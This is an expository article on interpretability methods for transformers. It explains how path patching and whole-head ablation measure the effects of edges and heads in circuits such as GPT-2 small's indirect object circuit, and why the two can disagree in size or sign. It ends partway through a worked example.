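# Path patching and whole-head ablation: measuring edges in transformer circuits, and why the two can disagree

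## What are heads, edges, ablation and patching in a transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, component by component. Much of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most large language models since. To learn what a component does, researchers change it while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Path patching changes what one component passes to one other component and holds the competing routes fixed. Whole-head ablation replaces an attention head's entire output and lets the rest of the model recompute. The two methods can disagree about the size of the same head's effect, and sometimes about its sign, because of how a transformer adds together the outputs of its components.

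### The residual stream

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the running sum of the original token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds its result, so a later layer can delete an earlier one's contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

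Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network that processes each position separately, while an attention head moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and a label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

A head reads three inputs from the residual stream, each through its own learned matrix. The query comes from the position where the head will add its output. The keys and values come from that position and the ones before it. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information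 from, and the values determine what information it takes. An upstream change can leave a head's values intact and still ruin its output by shifting attention to the wrong word.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply add. After the last layer the model normalises the finished sum and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}\Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)$$

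The normalisation is a complication because it divides the sum by a measure of the sum's own size, so removing one component slightly rescales all the others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by fixing the scale at its value in the clean run, the unmodified forward pass on the original prompt. Each logit is then a plain sum with one term per component. That term is the component's direct contribution, which is what its output adds to the logit without passing through any later head or MLP.

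### Nodes, edges and circuits

The input to every component is a sum of earlier outputs, so we can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, usually heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one node's output to one input of a later node, such as a head's query, or to the final output. In GPT-2 small, any head can receive input from any head in an earlier layer through its query, key or value, which gives 28,512 edges between heads alone.

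A path is a chain of edges. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, point out that a claim about paths can express more than a claim about nodes. Their example is a two-layer network in which the first layer's output reaches the end both directly along the residual stream and through the second layer. Suppose that both layers matter but the second doesn't use the first layer's output. A list of important nodes would include both layers without showing that the connection between them is unused. A list of important paths would show this by omitting the path that runs through both layers.

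A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour of the model. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### The indirect object task

The behaviour is completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name has already appeared twice. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

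The main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name (the indirect object) minus the logit of the wrong one (the subject). GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and ranks the correct name higher in 99.3% of them. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average probability of the correct name is only 49%, because much of the rest goes to words that are neither name.

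That gap between the two figures is one reason to prefer the logit difference. A component that makes any name more likely raises the "Mary" and "John" logits together, and the subtraction cancels this effect, so the metric isolates the choice between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds that the logit difference is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit counts for one unit regardless of what the other components add. By contrast, in the paper's example, raising a logit by 2 can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. However, the logit difference rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls, so the paper advises checking the two logits separately.

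### Replacing what a head produces

Ablating a whole head means replacing its output during a forward pass and recomputing everything that comes after it. Several replacement values are possible.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and object that zero is an arbitrary value. They note that later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing removes along with the information. Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with the head's average over a set of reference sentences. The mean keeps what is constant across the set (that the head is supplying a name) and loses what varies (which name). The subject's name always occurs twice in the task's own sentences, so an average over them would still encode the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged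 over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its actual output on another prompt. The replacement is therefore a vector the model does produce, but it also reflects the peculiarities of that prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each original and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

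Activation patching also replaces an activation, but the replacement is chosen more carefully. The researcher runs the model on a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for the information under study, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, substitutes one of the stored activations, and measures the change in the metric. The choice of counterfactual determines which components the experiment can detect. If all the names are replaced, any component that carries information about names can show an effect. Changing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave" to "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave" keeps the two opening names in place but switches which one is the indirect object, so the experiment identifies components that depend on that switch. A component that only handles the grammar has much the same activation in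 both runs, so patching it has little or no effect even if the model needs that component.

Patching can also go in the other direction, putting clean activations into a run on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Inserting clean activations tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting counterfactual ones tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, as does whole-head ablation.

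### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for the results come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug compares treated with untreated patients, with each group taking whatever aspirin they naturally would. For the direct effect, one gives the drug but keeps each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

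The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In another of Pearl's examples, doctors suspect a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The two effects also don't have to sum to the total effect, although Pearl shows that they do in linear models. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin. The direct effect is zero because holding aspirin at its untreated level disables the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment cures the patient.

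*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied these ideas to language models. An edit to the prompt, such as changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. The indirect effect through a neuron is the change in the model's relative probabilities of "he" and "she" when the prompt stays the same and only that neuron is set to the value it would have after the edit. This procedure is also called activation patching.

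McGrath and colleagues start from the component instead of the prompt, which shifts the terms by one step. What Vig and colleagues call the indirect effect of an edit through a component is, in the language of McGrath and colleagues, the total effect of changing that component. Their definitions use Pearl's do-operator, where $do(Z=z')$ means forcing the variable $Z$ to the value $z'$ regardless of its inputs. Let $Z$ be a head's output, $z$ its clean value and $z'$ the replacement. Let $u$ be the prompt, $Y$ the metric, and $M$ all the other components, with clean values $m(u)$. Then

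$$\text{total} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z,\, M=\tilde m)) - Y(u \mid do(Z=z))$$

Setting $Z$ to the value it already had changes nothing, so the subtracted term is always the metric in the clean run. Whole-head ablation measures the total effect, in which the head changes and everything downstream recomputes. For the direct effect, the other components stay frozen at their clean values, so the change can reach the output only along the edge from the head to the logits. Path patching extends this to edges that end elsewhere, such as at another head's query. For the indirect effect, the head keeps its clean value and the other components take their ablation values $\tilde m$.

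Direct and indirect effects are easier to separate in a transformer than in Pearl's medical cases because of the transformer's last step. With the normalisation scale fixed, the logits are a sum of direct contributions from the components. The total effect of ablating a head therefore equals its direct effect plus the changes that the ablation causes in the direct contributions of later components, even though those components are far from linear.

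Each of these effects is the metric after the intervention minus the metric before it. If ablating a head takes the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.00, the effect is −0.56. A negative effect means that the head had been raising the logit difference in favor of the correct answer, and a positive effect means that it had been lowering it. GPT-2 small has both kinds of head. When Wang and colleagues replaced what single heads send directly to the logits, the logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and rose sharply for heads 10.7 and 11.10.

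Some papers instead report a component's contribution, which is positive when the component helps. McGrath and colleagues use both conventions. They measure ablation as the value after minus the value before, but they measure a layer's direct importance as its contribution to the logit. When the replacement value is zero, the direct contribution and the direct effect have the same size but opposite signs. Anyone comparing the two measures has to flip the sign of one first.

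Even once the signs match, ablating a head can do less damage than changing its direct edge. McGrath and colleagues found less damage from ablation in most layers of the 7-billion-parameter model they studied. They had expected at least as much, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later components that relied on it. As an invented example, suppose that a head contributes +2.0 to a logit difference of 3.56. Zeroing only what it sends directly to the logits, with everything else frozen, gives 1.56, an effect of −2.0, and the head looks essential. Zeroing the whole head and recomputing the rest gives 3.46, an effect of −0.1, and the head looks almost irrelevant. If the scale is fixed, the contributions of later components must have risen by a total of 1.9 once the head was gone. The real case was almost as extreme. When Wang and colleagues knocked out heads 9.6,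 9.9 and 10.0 together, the logit difference fell by 5%.

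## How does path patching isolate a single edge?

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to trace the indirect object circuit backwards from the logits. An experiment starts with two prompts. The original, $x_{\text{orig}}$, is a sentence from the task, such as the example about Mary and John, which breaks off after "gave a drink to". The counterfactual, $x_{\text{new}}$, has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and there is no correct answer. The researcher then picks an attention head as the sender, and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream.

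### The four runs

The sender adds its output to a sum that every later component reads, so replacing that output would affect all of them, not just the receiver. To change only the edge between the sender and the receiver, path patching computes the receiver's new input in one run of the model and uses it in another.

The first two runs only collect data. The model processes $x_{\text{orig}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ without any intervention, and the researcher stores every activation.

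The third run uses $x_{\text{orig}}$ again. The researcher replaces the sender's output with its stored value from $x_{\text{new}}$ and freezes every other head at its clean output, so the change can reach the receiver only along the residual stream and through the MLP layers. If the other heads were not frozen, those between the sender and the receiver would also change their outputs, and the receiver would get a mixture of these changes and the sender's. The researcher records the query, key or value that the receiver would compute from the altered stream.

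The fourth run also starts from $x_{\text{orig}}$. The sender now keeps its clean output, and the researcher replaces only the receiver's input with the recorded one. The model then recomputes everything after the receiver. The edge score is the logit difference in this run minus that in the clean run, and Wang and colleagues average it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

```
clean   = run(x_orig)                  # store all activations
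counter = run(x_new)                   # store all activations

run(x_orig) with:                      # third run
    sender output       = counter[sender]
    other head outputs  = clean
    MLPs, normalisation = recompute
    save the receiver's input as new_input

patched = run(x_orig) with:            # fourth run
    receiver input      = new_input
    everything later    = recompute

edge_score = metric(patched) - metric(clean)
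```

When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the fourth run is unnecessary. Only the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the receiver, so the third run has already produced the logits.

As with the other effects, a negative score means the edge was helping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful edge has a positive score there.

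The freezing applies only between the sender and the receiver. In the fourth run, heads after the receiver respond to its changed output much as they would after an ablation, so the score for an edge into a query can include some compensation by later heads. For an edge to the logits, no heads come after the receiver, but MLP layers after the sender can still respond if the researcher lets them recompute.

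### From the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries

Wang and colleagues began with the edges to the logits and found heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They called these Name Mover Heads because the heads attend mainly to the indirect object and copy the name they attend to. They then looked for the earlier heads that make the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

An earlier head could affect this choice through a Name Mover's values, keys or queries. The researchers set aside the values because Name Movers seem to copy whatever name they find there. They also set aside the keys because the key for "Mary" is computed before the second "John" appears, so it probably contains little information about which name will repeat. That left the query, which each Name Mover computes at the last word, "to".

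If head 8.6 is the sender, a suitable counterfactual would be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". In the third run, 8.6 adds the output it had on the Alice sentence, every other head adds its clean output, and we record the queries the three Name Movers would compute. In the fourth run, 8.6 runs normally, and the Name Movers use the recorded queries with their ordinary keys and values. If 8.6 normally supplies information that steers the queries away from "John", the Name Movers should now attend more to "John" and copy that name more strongly, and the logit difference should fall.

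The researchers patched each earlier head in turn, and four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) produced a significant drop. Patching all four edges at once moved the Name Movers' attention from the indirect object to the first mention of the subject. The paper therefore calls these heads S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of these heads with their output on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, and let the rest of the model recompute. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right name had. This shows how much the answer depends on the four heads, but not where their output has its effect. Head 8.6 alone can affect 36 heads in the last three layers, each through a query, a key and a value, which makes 108 edges. It can also affect the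 logits directly and through MLP layers. Ablating the head would combine all these effects into one number, so we wouldn't know which receiver mattered, or which of its inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that patching a whole component can't distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens its effect. Patching A changes the output in both cases. Path patching from A directly to the output distinguishes them, because that edge has an effect only in the second structure.

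The result of path patching depends on which input of the receiving head is patched, as well as on which head receives it. Tracing the circuit one step further back, Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads depend mostly on their values, and that heads 0.1 and 3.0, which detect repeated words, help the task through those values. The same two heads also affect the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, but with the opposite sign. Removing head 0.1 would show only the net result of these two effects, which partly offset each other.

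*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same edge in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, by using path patching to trace the mover heads' queries back to three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13). The paper then intervened on this edge in another task, which asks for the colour of one of three objects. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of these questions right. The inhibition heads were active but unhelpful on this task, and patching their edges into the mover heads' queries improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

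Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell. This is stronger evidence for the edge than a patching score alone, since the researchers changed the sender and saw the predicted change at the receiver. One of the inhibition heads, 12.3, also has some direct effect on the logits, and a whole-head ablation would combine this with its effect on the mover heads.

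### Which components to freeze

In the third run, Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation. Their edge from one head to another therefore includes every route through the MLPs in between. For example, the MLPs of layers 7, 8 and 9 sit between head 7.3 and head 10.0. The change can pass through or around each one, which makes eight routes, and the method counts all eight as one "direct" edge.

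This choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later MLP reads the head's output and cancels 1.4 of it, so together they add 0.6. We then measure the edge from the head to the logits by setting the head's contribution to zero. If we freeze the MLP, it still subtracts 1.4, and the effect is −2.0. If we recompute the MLP, it no longer subtracts 1.4, and the effect is −0.6.

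Both numbers are correct, but they measure different edges. The −2.0 is the effect of the head's own output at the logits and matches its direct contribution. The −0.6 also includes the effect of MLPs processing that output. Someone who compared the direct contribution of 2.0 with the path patching score of −0.6 might conclude that other heads had compensated for 1.4, but no other head changed in this example.

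Normalisation causes a smaller version of the same issue. Suppose the other components contribute 3.0 to the logit difference, and removing the head's output lowers the divisor by 5%. Recomputing the normalisation raises their contribution to about 3.16, although none of their outputs changed. Fixing the divisor at its clean value, as McGrath and colleagues did, keeps the contribution at 3.0.

Recomputing the MLPs made sense for a study of attention heads, because it counts effects that pass through MLPs as part of the edges between heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. Those later MLPs therefore contribute substantially as a group, and the edges don't show their contribution separately.

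Descriptions of the method are often vague about which components stay frozen. Merullo and colleagues give a general recipe that freezes every component downstream of the sender except the receivers, but add that they let the MLPs recompute. A reader who implemented the general recipe would measure a different edge from theirs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Wang and colleagues in patching between pairs of heads. Its formula defines the receiving head's new activation by what happens when the sending head changes, and has no term for the heads in between. The score measures the effect of a single edge if those heads stay frozen, but the effect of every route between the two heads if they recompute.

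### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method from a sender and a receiver to any set of paths through any network. In their two-layer example, each layer, $f_0$ and then $f_1$, adds its output to its input:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from the input to the output. The method gives each appearance its own label:

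$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Here $x_3$ goes through both layers, $x_2$ only through the second, $x_1$ only through the first, and $x_0$ through neither. If all four are equal, we have the original network. To patch one path, we set its copy of the input to the counterfactual value and leave the other three unchanged. On a graph, we separate the paths by copying every node that feeds several others, along with everything upstream of it, until each copy feeds only one node.

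Simple functions can show how edges relate to whole components. Let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square its input, with a clean input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. The clean output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$.

| Inputs set to 0 | What this replaces | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | what $f_0$ sends to $f_1$ | 4 | −8 |
| $x_1$ | what $f_0$ sends to the output | 10 | −2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | everything $f_0$ sends | 2 | −10 |
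| $x_2$ | what the input sends directly to $f_1$ | 7 | −5 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | everything $f_1$ receives | 3 | −9 |

The two edges that leave $f_0$ have effects of −8 and −2, and replacing its whole output has an effect of −10. The separate effects sum to the total because the two paths meet only at the output, where the network adds them. The two edges that enter $f_1$ have effects of −8 and −5, which sum to −13, but their joint effect is −9 because $f_1$ squares the total of its inputs. The difference of 4 is an interaction, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. In a deep transformer, most of the edges that leave a head meet again inside later heads and MLPs, so we shouldn't expect the head's edge scores to sum to its total effect.

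Path patching corresponds to the path-specific effect in causal mediation analysis. Pearl defines this effect by changing a cause along chosen paths while every other path keeps the reference value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their calculation is a deterministic version of Pearl's, with the clean prompt as the reference value and the counterfactual prompt as the changed value.

An edge between two heads is the set of all paths that reach the sender by any route, go on to the receiver without passing through another head, and continue to the logits by any route. Path patching feeds $x_{\text{new}}$ to these paths and $x_{\text{orig}}$ to all the others. We can make the set smaller by also excluding paths that pass through MLPs between the sender and the receiver, which is equivalent to freezing those MLPs during patching.

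### What an induction head reads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested path patching in 2023 on a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The model is small by current standards, but the experiment shows what whole-head ablation does not measure.

The behaviour under study was induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. In this model, attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and that 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads.

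The researchers turned the explanation into a claim about the inputs to 1.5 and 1.6. The values and queries should need only the token at their own position, straight from the embedding. The keys should need only what head 0.0 provides. To test the claim, the researchers left the named paths intact and fed text from another document to the remaining paths into the induction heads. They then measured how much the loss on each token changed, where the loss is the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. The score is the proportion explained:

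$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss with only the named paths intact}}{\text{average change in loss with no path through the two heads intact}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means the named paths reproduce the model's loss on every example, and a score of 0% means they do no better than replacing the two heads' outputs entirely.

The simple explanation scored 28.2%. A second version also let the values and queries use their own token after it had passed through the first layer's heads. For the keys, it let any first-layer head supply the previous token, but removed all tokens before that one.

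| Input to the induction heads | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The values and queries improved a lot, which means the induction heads read the current token partly in a form the first layer has already processed. The keys hardly improved, and the researchers suspected that earlier tokens mattered too. Some first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens, so the induction heads might be matching sequences longer than one token. Allowing a window of three tokens in the keys and queries raised the overall score to 55.2%.

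The researchers then looked at tokens where the reduced model did worse than the original. Many were words that had already appeared in the text, such as names, even where no sequence had repeated. They proposed that head 1.5 also has a simpler mechanism that copies tokens that tend to recur. This mechanism requires the keys to contain the identity of the token at their own position, which the simple explanation had left out. Adding the paths that carry this information for head 1.5 brought the score to 73.5%.

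Removing the two heads would have given only the denominator of the formula, an average change in loss of 0.702 per token. That number is the same for every version of the explanation, so it can't be used to choose between them. Nothing could have compensated for the removal, since the two heads are in the last layer and the model has no MLPs. The researchers' experiment showed which information enters through each input, which removing the heads can't show because it discards all the inputs together.

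A quarter of the effect remained unexplained at the end, and even a high score shows only that the named paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. Any group that contains a majority reproduces the result perfectly, even though the voters outside it do the same job. Backup heads in a language model could be missed in the same way.

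### Cost, and the difference between an edge and a full path

Testing every edge takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small on the order of 10,000, with one forward pass to test each. This is consistent with the four runs above, because only the fourth has to be repeated for each edge. The first two are common to all edges, and the third run can record the inputs of every later head at once. With 200 pairs of prompts, testing the 28,512 edges between heads still takes about 5.7 million forward passes.

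Wang and colleagues needed far fewer tests because they worked backwards from the logits and considered only edges into receivers they had already found. With the three Name Movers' queries as a joint receiver, at most 120 heads can be senders. But this search can miss a head whose only receivers looked unimportant at an earlier step.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by discarding some heads before patching. One of its two filters compares each head's activity on the clean and counterfactual prompts and drops heads whose activity barely changes. The filters shrank the search by 56% on average and gave a speed-up of 59.63% to 93.27%. However, in GPT-2 small the comparison filter alone kept only about 86% of the heads that path patching had identified, so *APP* keeps every head that passes either filter.

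Another option is to estimate all the scores from gradients, which takes a few passes regardless of the number of edges. *Beyond Patching* notes that the simplest version underestimates an edge when small changes to its input have little effect but the full replacement has a large one.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) argue in *IPE* that even a perfectly measured edge is too coarse, because patching it includes the influence of many other routes. The sender's output depends on everything before it, and the receiver's changed output reaches the logits through everything after it. In the indirect object circuit, patching the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 changes 9.9's query, which alters what 9.9 adds to the residual stream. Heads in layers 10 and 11 then respond to that change, and the edge's score includes their responses.

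Brunello and colleagues isolate a complete path by passing along only the change that each component causes in the next. Let the path run from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the logits, and let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the components' clean inputs and $x'_a$ the counterfactual input to $a$. The change at each step is

$$\Delta m_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a)$$

$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

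$$\Delta m_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

The method adds $\Delta m_c$ to the final state of the residual stream and computes the logits. Components off the path receive none of the changes, so they can't compensate. In whole-head ablation, by contrast, the change spreads to every later component.

The number of full paths grows exponentially with depth, so Brunello and colleagues can't test them all. They build paths backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that extending a path never increases its effect, and the assumption can fail. If two extensions have large effects with opposite signs, the partial path's effect may fall below the threshold, and the search then misses both extensions.

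On the indirect object task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. It also did no better than ordinary edge patching on a public benchmark for circuit discovery. With counterfactual inputs on GPT-2 small, it scored 2.24 for circuit performance, compared with 2.30 for edge patching (higher is better). On a larger model, Qwen-2.5, the scores were 0.35 and 1.21. Brunello and colleagues attribute the weak result on Qwen to a search that found too few edges. Because the benchmark scores edges, they also had to convert their paths back into edges by adding up the scores of all the paths that contained each edge. The results don't settle whether full paths describe a mechanism better, but full paths haven't yet produced better lists of edges.

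In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that removing components one at a time loses the causal dependencies between connected components, and they work with chains of components instead.

### Other uses of the name

Some papers use "path patching" to mean ordinary activation patching of a whole head. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) specifies no receiver and freezes no later heads, so the result is the head's total effect. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a network that classifies particle jets, describes path patching as an intervention on individual head outputs and reports a "direct effect" for each head. Whether that effect measures an edge depends on how the later heads were treated. Andersen and colleagues specify senders and receivers in their experiments, but their literature review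 describes the method as replacing the activations of individual components.

The label makes no difference for heads in the last layer. Africa found the largest effect at head 11.7 of GPT-2 small, and no head comes after layer 11. Patching the whole head therefore gives the same result as patching its edge to the logits with the MLP and normalisation recomputed. Heads 0.4 and 0.8, which were in the circuit for every version of the verb task, are followed by eleven more layers of heads. Their scores combine the effects of thousands of edges and don't show which of those edges matter.

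## Why can an edge and the whole head have effects of opposite sign?

In GPT-2 small, only one MLP layer comes after the heads in the last layer. A head in an earlier layer also feeds later heads, and some of these may shift the logits in the opposite direction. If their effect is larger than the head's direct effect, replacing only what the head sends directly to the logits lowers the logit difference, but replacing the head's whole output raises it.

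An edge score and an ablation can also disagree if they use different replacement values, such as an activation from another prompt for one and zeros for the other. The worked examples below use the same replacement value for both, so any disagreement comes from the routes through the network.

### Splitting the total effect by route

Let $h$ be a head's clean output and $h'$ the replacement. Suppose the output takes two routes, one directly to the logits and one through later components. We give each route its own copy of the output, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with a network's input, and write the metric as $F(h_1, h_2)$. The first copy goes directly to the logits and the second goes to the later components. In the clean run both copies equal $h$. The three effects are

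$$E_{\text{direct}} = F(h', h) - F(h, h)$$

$$E_{\text{later}} = F(h, h') - F(h, h)$$

$$E_{\text{total}} = F(h', h') - F(h, h)$$

and they are related by

$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{direct}} + E_{\text{later}} + X$$

$$X = F(h', h') - F(h, h') - F(h', h) + F(h, h)$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any network. $X$ is the interaction. In medical statistics, *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses the same expression for the part of a treatment's effect that requires both the treatment and the change it causes in an intermediate variable.

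The first two terms of $X$ give the effect of the direct edge when the later components have already changed. The last two terms subtract the edge's effect when those components are still clean. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the first effect the "total" direct effect and the second the "pure" direct effect. Path patching measures the pure effect because it holds competing routes at their clean values. If there is an interaction, changing the later components before the direct edge would give a different number for the same edge.

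With more than two routes, the total effect is the sum of the separate effects, plus a term for every pair of routes, every group of three and so on. In *AtP*, a paper about finding important components with little compute, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of patching several components together that includes the terms for pairs but leaves out those for larger groups.

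The interaction is zero when the metric is a sum of one function of $h_1$ and another function of $h_2$, even if those functions are nonlinear. A head's direct edge and its route through later components satisfy this condition if we fix the normalisation scale and use the logit difference, because their contributions are then only added together at the end. If we recompute the normalisation scale or measure a log probability instead, the two routes interact at the last step.

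The head's edges into later components can still interact, because their effects may combine in an attention score or an MLP before reaching the final sum.

### A helpful edge from a head that does harm

Suppose a head's output is a single number $a$, and a later component $b$ reads it and pushes the other way:

$$y = 5 + 2a + b, \qquad b = -3a$$

Here $y$ is the logit difference, the clean value of $a$ is 1 and the replacement is 0.

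| What we change | $a$ at the output | $b$ | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −3 | 4 | |
| The direct edge | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| The route through $b$ | 1 | 0 | 7 | +3 |
| The whole head | 0 | 0 | 5 | +1 |

Removing the direct edge lowers the model's score by 2, but removing the whole head raises it by 1, so the edge helps even though the head as a whole does harm. Both results are correct because removing the head's other paths raises the score by 3. With no interaction between the paths, the total effect is −2 + 3 = +1.

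If we write $b = -ca$, then $c$ measures how strongly the later component opposes the head. The direct effect is −2 for every $c$, while the effect of ablating the head is $c - 2$. At $c = 1$, ablation has half the direct effect. At $c = 2$, the head seems to do nothing, and above 2 the effect of ablation is positive. If $c$ is negative, the later component adds to the head's effect, and ablation does more damage than changing the direct edge.

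The signs can also be the other way round. With $y = 5 - a + b$ and $b = 3a$, the head lowers the logit difference directly but raises it by more through $b$. Changing the direct edge has an effect of +1, and ablating the head has an effect of −2. A researcher who looked only at direct effects would list this head as harmful, although the model does worse without it.

### A backup that adds nothing in the clean run

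In the example with $b = -3a$, the later component was already at work before we changed anything. A backup is different because it becomes active only when the head is gone:

$$y = 5 + 3a + b, \qquad b = 2(1 - a)$$

In the clean run $a = 1$, so $b = 0$ and $y = 8$. Changing only the direct edge lowers $y$ to 5, an effect of −3. Changing only the input to $b$ raises $y$ to 10, an effect of +2, because the head still contributes 3 and the backup adds 2. Ablating the whole head lowers $y$ to 7, an effect of −1.

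This backup replaces two thirds of the head's contribution, so ablating the head has a third of the effect of removing its direct edge. The two effects have the same sign because the backup is weaker than the head. With $b = 4(1 - a)$, the backup would more than replace the head's contribution, and ablation would have an effect of +1.

Path patching can detect compensation. The direct edge's score leaves out the backup's effect, but the edge into the backup has a score of +2. However, a search that starts from the components with the largest direct contributions may never reach that edge, because the backup adds nothing to the logits in the clean run.

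Testing one edge at a time can fail even if the search covers every edge. Suppose two heads do the same job and the backup responds only when both are missing:

$$y = 5 + 3a_1 + 3a_2 + b, \qquad b = 2(1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

The clean value of $y$ is 11. The edge from the first head to $b$ scores 0 because $1 - a_2$ is still 0, and the edge from the second head to $b$ also scores 0. Ablating either head alone has an effect of −3, which equals the score of its direct edge. Ablating both has an effect of −4, not the −6 we get by adding their separate effects. To find the backup through $b$, we have to change both edges into $b$ at once or ablate both heads together.

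### When the edge scores don't add up

Now suppose a head has no direct edge to the logits, and it affects both the query and the key of one later head. The attention score depends on the product of the two, so a simple version is

$$y = 4qk, \qquad q = a, \quad k = a$$

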